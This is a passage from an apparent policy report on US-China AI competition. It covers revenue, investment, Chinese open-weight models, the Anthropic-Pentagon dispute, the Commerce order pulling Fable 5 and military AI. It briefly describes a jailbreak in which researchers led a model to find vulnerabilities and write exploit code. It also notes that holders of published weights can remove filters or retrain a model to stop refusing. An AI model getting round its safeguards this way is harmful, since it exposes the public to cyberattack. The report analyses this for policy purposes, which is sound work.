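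The comparison also leaves out revenue on both sides. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models. Alibaba reported $1.82 billion from all its AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to $7.3 billion a year. Using that number would raise the Chinese total to about $16 billion, or 15 per cent of the American one. But the American total omits Google, Microsoft and Meta, so a complete count wouldn't necessarily put China closer to the United States.

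Chinese developers have many users. MiniMax's consumer apps had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6 per cent of them paid. About 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid that year, so a low share of paying users is not unique to Chinese apps. But Chinese apps charge less. MiniMax's standard video subscription costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax's gross margin on consumer apps was under 5 per cent.

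These ratios could change quickly. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that Zhipu's grew about twentyfold over the same months, from $74 million to $1.6 billion. In dollars, however, the two American companies added about fifty times as much as Zhipu.

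### Investment and Chinese state money

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures cover money that investors put into private companies, so they exclude most Chinese state funding and what large technology companies spend on their own data centres.

China's government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, including AI, over a decade, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. That averages about $91 billion a year. If all of it had gone to AI, China's total AI investment for 2025 would have been about $104 billion, still little more than a third of American private investment in AI. The amount that went to AI must be far smaller, so counting these funds doesn't close the gap. State banks, cheap land and local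 subsidies would also add to China's total, but nobody has measured well by how much.

The gap in data-centre spending is smaller. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion in the United States. This ratio of nearly 6 to 1 is close to the 7 to 1 ratio in compute, as one would expect, because most of the money buys chips and the buildings that house them. State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. In chips and servers, state investors supply 47 per cent and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14 per cent. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state programme would favour chips over model developers.

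Those companies therefore depend on private investors, and far more private capital is available in America. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while all Chinese AI start-ups together raised $16.2 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The figures come from datasets with different methods, but that could not plausibly explain a tenfold gap.

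Neither American nor Chinese AI companies are paying for their expansion out of AI revenue. Five American hyperscalers had $191 billion left after investment in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they raised $163 billion of debt in those six months. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu went from a surplus of 170 billion yuan to a deficit of 16 billion. The Chinese companies have not turned to the bond market as the American ones have, so a fall in share prices could restrict their spending even if Washington allowed more chip exports to China.

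### Chinese models abroad

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one interface, publishes how much text each model handles, measured in tokens (fragments of words). In September 2026 Chinese models handled 46.4 per cent of tokens and American models 35.7 per cent, Exame reports. By the end of October the Chinese share was about 69 per cent among the fifty most used models, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. Even among American companies using the platform, Chinese models had handled at least 30 per cent of tokens every week since early February.

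Money on OpenRouter goes elsewhere. Anthropic had 14.8 per cent of the tokens and more than half of the spending, so its average token brought in at least

(0.50 / 0.148) / (0.50 / 0.852) ≈ 5.8

times as much as everyone else's. Price is the main reason developers choose Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash charges $0.28 for a million tokens of output, while Claude Opus 4.8 charges $25, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*.

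Publishing the weights reduces the developer's income further, because anybody with enough chips can sell the same model. Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August 2026 and released the weights at the same time. Twelve other companies were selling it within a day, and 26 by 15 September, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. Use of the model grew by 17 per cent over those weeks, but Zhipu's share of that use fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about $8 of every $100 customers spend on its models.

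Much of the rest goes to whoever runs the chips, which may well be an American company. Airbnb says it makes limited use of Chinese models, and only through approved providers in the United States. Chinese developers are trying to recover some of this money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and earn over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google make from it. Such terms may be difficult to enforce because American copyright usually requires a human author, and an automated process produces a model's weights.

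OpenRouter traffic exaggerates China's position in the wider market, because the platform's users are disproportionately independent developers, who choose models for themselves and care about price. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's generally favourable analysis of the Chinese models, acknowledges that apps such as ChatGPT have far more traffic than OpenRouter. Business spending also suggests a smaller position. Among American companies that pay for AI through the finance firm Ramp, 6.1 per cent paid for platforms that serve open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Fortune (2026). That figure misses companies that run the models on their own machines.

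China's gains from this are harder to measure. Foreign developers build tools around its models, learn their quirks and find their faults free of charge. If enough of them do this, Chinese formats and conventions could become the default for cheap AI. But Beijing can't revoke published weights, so it has less coercive power over these users than Washington has over customers of a closed American model.

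### Ding's case for diffusion

The country that leads in inventing AI ranks only 21st in using it, which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would consider important but not surprising. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power mainly by spreading across an economy. He disputes the "leading sector" account, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industry and keeping the profits.

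Ding's strongest example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, the most glamorous science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power after its firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, though many Americans had expected it to. Ding attributes this to American businesses' wider adoption of computers. He traces such differences largely to training, because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to businesses such as breweries and banks, and a few brilliant laboratories can't replace them.

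China's policy follows a similar logic. Its "AI Plus" plan aims for over 70 per cent penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission, describes China as trying to win through widespread adoption and repeated improvement instead of a single breakthrough. The paper does not settle whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because it is short of chips.

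Present data only partly support Ding's argument. They show that the country that invents a technology doesn't always use it most widely. Ireland, France and seventeen other economies, all ranked below the Emirates, have overtaken the United States in the share of adults using AI, though they mostly use American models. The data can't show that wide use leads to power. Rich countries adopt AI faster, so a correlation between adoption and wealth may only mean that wealth pays for adoption. Nor will the Emirates become a great power just by having three-quarters of their adults use a chatbot. On Microsoft's figures, they have some 6.6 million users, compared with about 73 million in the United States and about 154 million in China, even at the doubtful 16 per cent adoption rate for China.

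The larger difficulty is that neither Microsoft nor Anthropic measures what Ding means by diffusion. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, and so does an engineer who has rebuilt a production line around AI. There is little evidence on business use, and it often comes from companies that sell AI. Baidu, for example, says 81 per cent of Chinese companies use AI agents in core operations, a claim that deserves some suspicion. Rhodium finds China level with the G7 and its partners in models, behind them in digital applications and services, and far ahead in connected devices. On that evidence, China may lead in using AI in factories and the United States in using it in offices. The history also covers decades, whereas ChatGPT appeared only in 2022.

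Unlike a factory that bought an electric motor, a company that rents a closed AI model loses it if the owner cuts off access. Because of this difference from the earlier technologies Ding studied, a country that spreads AI through its economy can become more dependent on the models' owners, which gives them leverage.

### Hirschman's measure of dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman developed a way to describe that kind of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he tried to explain how Nazi Germany had gained so much influence over its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany accounted for over half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Both governments knew that stopping the trade would be a disaster for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany.

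Let t be what buyer B spends each year on services from country A, m everything B spends on such services, and r all the revenue that A's firms earn from them. Then

B's dependence on A = t / m

A's dependence on B = t / r.

A hypothetical country spends $1 billion a year on AI services, 90 per cent of it with firms in one supplier country. Those firms earn $22.5 billion a year in total, so the buyer's $900 million is 4 per cent of their revenue. The buyer's dependence (0.90) is therefore 22.5 times the seller's (0.04). If the buyer stopped buying, firms growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 would replace the lost revenue in about a week.

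Hirschman recognized that leverage depends on how hard each side would find it to replace the other, which shares of trade only partly indicate. Suppose a cut-off costs the buyer $300 million a month in disrupted work and the sellers $75 million in lost fees. If the buyer needs six months to find another supplier, it loses $1.8 billion and the sellers lose $450 million.

If the buyer keeps a copy of a good open-weight model and enough chips to run it, and can switch within two weeks, its loss falls to about $150 million. The sellers' loss may grow, because a customer that has learnt to manage without them might never return, and they would then forgo $900 million a year. The shares of 90 and 4 per cent are unchanged, but the threat to cut off access is much weaker. A buyer can stockpile chips but not answers from somebody else's model, so a working substitute is its only real protection.

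Buyers can also gain leverage by acting together. Ten countries like this one would account for 40 per cent of the sellers' revenue, which no company would give up lightly. But it would be hard to get ten governments to suspend a service their own businesses want over a dispute that concerns only one of them.

### What a ranking rewards

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries by combining dozens of indicators, including research papers, private investment and infrastructure, into a single score. Users can set the weight of each indicator. With Stanford's own weights, the United States ranked first, China second and India third in the late 2025 edition.

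The usual method is to put each indicator on a common scale, multiply it by its weight and add up the results. An example with two indicators, compute and adoption, shows how much the result depends on the weights. The leader in each indicator gets 100 points, and every other country gets points in proportion. The compute shares are 72 per cent for the United States, 10 per cent for China and an assumed 1 per cent for the Emirates. The adoption rates are Microsoft's figures, including the 16 per cent for China.

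| Weights | United States | China | Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half compute, half share of adults using AI | 73 | 18 | 51 |
| One-fifth compute, four-fifths share of adults | 56 | 20 | 80 |
| Half compute, half number of users | 74 | 57 | 3 |
| One-fifth compute, four-fifths number of users | 58 | 83 | 4 |

Each of the three countries comes first in at least one row. When adoption is measured as a share of adults, China overtakes the Emirates only if compute gets about 86 per cent of the weight, but China is far ahead when adoption is measured as a number of people. Whether to divide by population therefore matters as much as the weights, though it gets much less attention. A share is suited to judging how well a country's people are served, while a total is more useful for comparing power. The scores also depend on the accuracy of the data. If China's true adoption rate were 32 per cent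 instead of 16, the American score in the last row would drop from 58 to 39, even with no change in American use of AI.

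## Who decides who may use a frontier model?

The company that built a model decides day to day who may use it, unless it has published the weights. It sets the terms of use and can close accounts. Two disputes in 2026 showed how far the US government can override these decisions. The Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work after the company refused a contract term, and the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models off the market worldwide with one letter. So far the government has been better at stopping the use of a model than at getting one on its own terms.

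### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government then went further than buyers usually do in such disputes, when they simply go elsewhere. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reports, and in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating it a "supply chain risk". This label lets the department bar its staff and contractors from using a company's products in defence work.

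Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March relied on two statutes, a defence procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, as Anthropic (2026) sets out in its appeal brief. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. A federal judge in California blocked the designation under the procurement law in March, but the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, left the FASCSA designation in force in April. For the next few months, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not for the Pentagon.

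On 27 August the California court ruled that the first designation was invalid. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a Pentagon official said after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. That was correct because the FASCSA designation still stood. The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

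The rulings differ largely because the two statutes cover different risks. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will do so. The D.C. Circuit therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile, only that Claude might fail the military during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

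The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority held that the company still had influence because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning could apply to any developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. In a court brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials argued that developers will be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They also noted that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal findings.

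The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander can't risk discovering in the middle of an operation that the software won't carry out a task. That is a good reason for the military not to buy Claude, but a weaker one for barring every contractor from using it in defence work, much of which is far from any battlefield.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon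 can exclude Anthropic, though according to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The designation has not made Anthropic give up its two limits. The company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by August 2026. A customer that small has little leverage as a buyer, though the loss of business with defence contractors may be much larger. The designation has also hurt the Pentagon, which remains interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity capabilities.

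### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on this framework stated that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence for new models.

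A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was intended for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before approving its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

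On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world (News Times, 2026). The requirement exempted lawful US residents but covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may show roughly where customers are, but not their nationality. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed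 available.

### The reasons each side gave

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he apparently gave no evidence that the models created this danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that his letter contained no specific details. It also said that what seemed to be officials' real concern, a "jailbreak", or way around Fable 5's safeguards, had been described to it only verbally.

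Amazon researchers produced the jailbreak by prompting Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable 5 could still do these tasks with other models.

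Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that no statute set out a fair, transparent process for doing so. It said that treating every narrow jailbreak this way would essentially halt all new frontier releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), a congresswoman asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

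Anthropic has the better evidence on the jailbreak itself. It is reporting on its own product, but outsiders can repeat its tests on other models, and in S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler offered no comparable results. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards as they stood at the time of the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which weakens Kessler's defence. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and officials may have had classified reasons for concern.

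### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. He cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that provision before.

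It is legally unclear whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company exports technology when it sends it abroad or when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers, but never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

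The government could reply that foreign developers can "distil" a model, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the essay notes that engineers can also painstakingly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, and the rules still don't treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Under another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make controlled goods. That would avoid the problem of release, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. His order was easier to defend as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them the weights probably is a release.

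Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

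A business user of Claude sued over the order on 23 June, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. Even an order with a weak legal basis can be effective when a company has 90 minutes to respond and its managers risk prosecution. The full ruling in California on the Pentagon designation took almost six months, and a new frontier model can lose much of its commercial advantage in that time.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

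The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it said it had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. It also said it would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and set aside computing power for official testing. Some of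 this continued earlier cooperation. None of the published commitments covers the surveillance and weapons uses at issue in the Pentagon dispute.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In September Lutnick told Axios (2026) that the government trusted Anthropic again, saying "They've done what we asked." Three weeks later, the government won its case in the D.C. Circuit for keeping the company out of defence work.

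### Staged release and the White House accord

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. It wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved each customer's access. If so, the government had a veto over OpenAI's customers. The Next Web calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier release under a government-managed access list.

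Under the executive order of 2 June, developers and officials choose early users together, but only if the developer agrees. OpenAI agreed, though outsiders cannot tell how voluntarily. It had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking, but refusing would also have been risky two weeks after the Fable 5 order. Kessler made the threat of restrictions almost explicit in July, when he told Congress that developers who ignored the voluntary path knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

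On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Officials could take a model offline in an evening, but they apparently had no comparable power to require an audit. Export law lets them restrict foreigners' access, and procurement law lets them choose suppliers, but neither gives them general authority over how an American company tests a model or sells it to Americans. They have relied on requests instead, which companies will probably take seriously after June 2026. But the standards can change with each case or administration, and developers can't know in advance what will trigger an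 order.

### Developers and the companies that house them

A developer's most obvious power is to refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and before Fable 5 it had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking skills. A developer also decides during training what a model will decline to do, and that decision remains in the weights after a customer receives them. A government that took the weights by force would still need engineers who knew how to run the model, fix its faults and build the next one.

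Most developers rent their computing power, however, which gives the hyperscalers a say as well. Amazon's position in the Fable 5 affair shows how many roles one company can have. It sells Claude through its cloud, its researchers wrote the report that alarmed the government, and it is now helping Anthropic to draft an industry scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It is also Anthropic's landlord. If its two data centres for Anthropic held the expected 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, at two-thirds of an H100 each, their share of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 was

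(1.3 × 0.67) / 1.2 ≈ 0.7.

Amazon may therefore have supplied around 70 per cent of Anthropic's compute, though both numbers are estimates and the chips may not all have been running. Anthropic could not quickly replace so much capacity.

But Amazon would suffer too if it cut Anthropic off. It would lose the rent on more than a million chips and one of its cloud's main attractions, and other customers would worry about being cut off next. A hyperscaler is therefore more likely to influence a developer through prices, contracts and early warnings to officials than by cutting off its access to chips. Google and Meta develop models on chips they own, so no cloud provider can pressure them this way.

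All of these companies are subject to American law. To escape it, a developer would have to move its weights, staff and chips abroad, and the US government could try to forbid the export of the weights. Foreign governments can offer tax breaks and other incentives, but they can't protect a company whose data centres and engineers are in the United States. A later section covers their responses to the June order.

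### China's hold over its developers

Chinese developers have less room to refuse. The intelligence and data laws described earlier oblige them to cooperate with the security services, and the forced unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus showed that moving to Singapore doesn't necessarily free a company from Chinese control. Rules in force since August 2023 also require developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the mainland public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A Chinese company that publicly refused to let the army use its model could not defend itself in an independent court.

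Beijing has so far let its developers publish many of their best models, but it has reportedly planned to limit foreign use of Chinese frontier models. It could tell companies to withhold the weights of new models, stop selling access to foreigners, or both. It already has legal means to restrict the weights. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers transfers of controlled technology to foreigners. That year the government also added several AI techniques to a separate list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

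Such limits would let Beijing threaten to cut foreign users off from a model, which it cannot do now. They might also help Chinese developers earn more abroad, since other companies now sell the same published models for less. But foreign developers choose Chinese models largely because they are cheap and anyone can run them. If new models came only as a service that Beijing could cut off, many of these customers would probably leave, and the threat would affect fewer people. Users could also keep running the older models that were already published.

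### American proposals against Chinese models

American politicians have also proposed restricting Chinese models in the United States. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would bar only federal agencies from using models from China and other adversaries, with some exceptions.

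A ban on federal use of Chinese models is fairly easy to enforce, because the government controls its own computers. A general ban would mostly affect companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run these models for paying customers. Those companies would obey it, but inspectors would have trouble finding copies on private machines.

The Commerce Department might not need a new law to attempt a broader ban. A 2019 executive order lets it block technology from foreign adversaries that threatens American networks. A Harvard Law Review essay considers the order a poor basis for the Fable 5 directive because it was designed for imports, but that makes it a better fit for Chinese models. However, the order rests on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. The essay argues that a model and its outputs may qualify for this exemption, and a freely downloadable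 model file seems at least as good a candidate.

The security argument for a ban is weaker when an American company runs Chinese weights on its own servers, because its data need not go to China. The developer could still have trained in a bias or a hidden fault. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument against Anthropic when it held that a developer can influence a model through training alone. That reasoning would apply more strongly to a developer that must obey Chinese intelligence law. But a ban would not stop foreign attackers from continuing to use Kimi to find the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5.

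### Published weights

Anyone can copy a model's published weights and pass them on. The developer can delete the download page or change the licence for later versions, but it has no technical means of deleting or changing existing copies. It also loses control over safeguards. The filters that block dangerous requests to Fable 5 are separate programs on Anthropic's servers. Someone who runs published weights can leave such filters out or retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

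| Who wants to stop a use | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can close the account at once | Can only withhold later versions |
| Cloud company running the model | Can stop serving it, within its contract | Can stop serving it, but others can take over |
| Developer's government | Can order the developer to cut users off | Can forbid new publications |
| User's government | Can ban and block the service | Can ban use, but may not find private copies |

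Running the file still takes hardware. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so

671 / 80 ≈ 8.4,

and the model needs at least nine chips just to hold it. Servers usually contain eight, so an operator would use two of them. The 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 600 for the text of users' conversations and other working data. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the model to about 336 gigabytes, and it then fits on a single server, though its answers may get slightly worse.

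That is within reach of a university or a medium-sized company. Serving a whole country takes far more hardware, because each copy can answer only a limited number of people at once. Export controls on chips therefore do little to stop a foreign government from running a published model, but they can limit how many people it serves. For example, a Chinese company can use about 750 H100s at a foreign data centre without an American licence, which is enough to run 46 copies of R1 at 16 chips per copy.

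The operator also needs electricity, a secure building and engineers to do the work that a closed model's developer does for its customers, such as fixing faults and watching for misuse. The operator has no right to the next version. If Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped publishing models, their foreign users could keep the ones they had and retrain them for new tasks, but to get a better model they would have to find one elsewhere or pay to build it.

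## How does AI capacity become military power?

A state's stock of AI chips is a poor guide to what its armed forces can do with AI. Running a finished model takes little computing power, but armed forces also need permission to use the model, secure networks, reliable data, links to their weapons and trained staff. The United States has gone furthest in combining these. It and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and AI helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the war was still going on nine months later. Ukraine has no frontier model and few AI chips, but it has made AI useful at the front.

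A rough calculation shows how little compute is involved. The main American targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, may have about 80,000 users. Suppose a language model writes a million tokens a day for each of them, and one H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second, a realistic rate for a large model serving many people at once. They would need

(80,000 × 1,000,000) / (86,400 × 1,000) ≈ 926 chips.

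The United States has AI computing capacity equivalent to about 14 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even if automated agents multiplied military demand for computing power a hundredfold, it would take up less than 1 per cent of this capacity. Training models takes far more computing power, but companies already train them for their civilian customers.

### Horowitz on money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and a military that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. Rich states have an advantage when an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits. They can lose it when the innovation threatens what a military sees as its main job, or the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots.

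His standard example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented it in 1918 but was devoted to battleships, and at first used the aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expected Project Maven, then a new Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, to be fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's career. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier but that the US military stopped funding. Maven has since spread through the US military, while *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* still predicts that physical autonomous systems will be among the harder technologies to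 adopt. This fits the theory, though software is usually easier to distribute than aircraft anyway.

The theory also helps explain how long a lead lasts. Commercial technologies spread faster than purely military ones, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Horowitz therefore thought first movers would gain little if armies could use much the same AI as businesses, but more if the best military uses came from secret research or if computing costs shut out most countries. Published weights have made the models easy to get, but the years of work that went into connecting them to a military's data and weapons are much harder to copy.

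### Five steps from a model to a weapon

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Maven as a map-based interface, built by the software company Palantir, that brings together intelligence, targets and available weapons.

A military first needs access to a model. Palantir and Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to bring Claude to classified networks. When the Iran war began, Claude provided the language-model functions in the US military's Maven system, just as the Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic.

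The second step is getting software onto those networks. They are closed to the public internet, so a company's software has to be installed and approved inside them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he couldn't simply turn on other models because his department had relied on a single AI vendor. By May 2026, the department had agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

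Assembling the data took longer. In 2024 CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, many in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts had previously spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

The fourth step connects the analysis to weapons and commanders. Officers used to copy detections by hand between eight or nine systems. A Maven user can now select a detected vehicle, compare nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Most of this doesn't depend on a frontier model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, because Maven's image recognition and damage assessment are older than any large language model.

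Finally, people have to learn the system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that the United States used in Iraq in 2003. Maven reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which sells Maven, says the number doubles every six months, which would bring it to over 80,000 by May 2026.

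### What is known about three militaries

American commanders confirm that they use AI but say little about which systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he named no products. The reports about Claude come from unnamed people who spoke to the *Washington Post*. According to The Decoder's summary, they said the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One says that Claude doesn't recommend targets but helps the other parts of Maven work together. Both accounts could be true if older software recommended the targets, but outsiders can't check.

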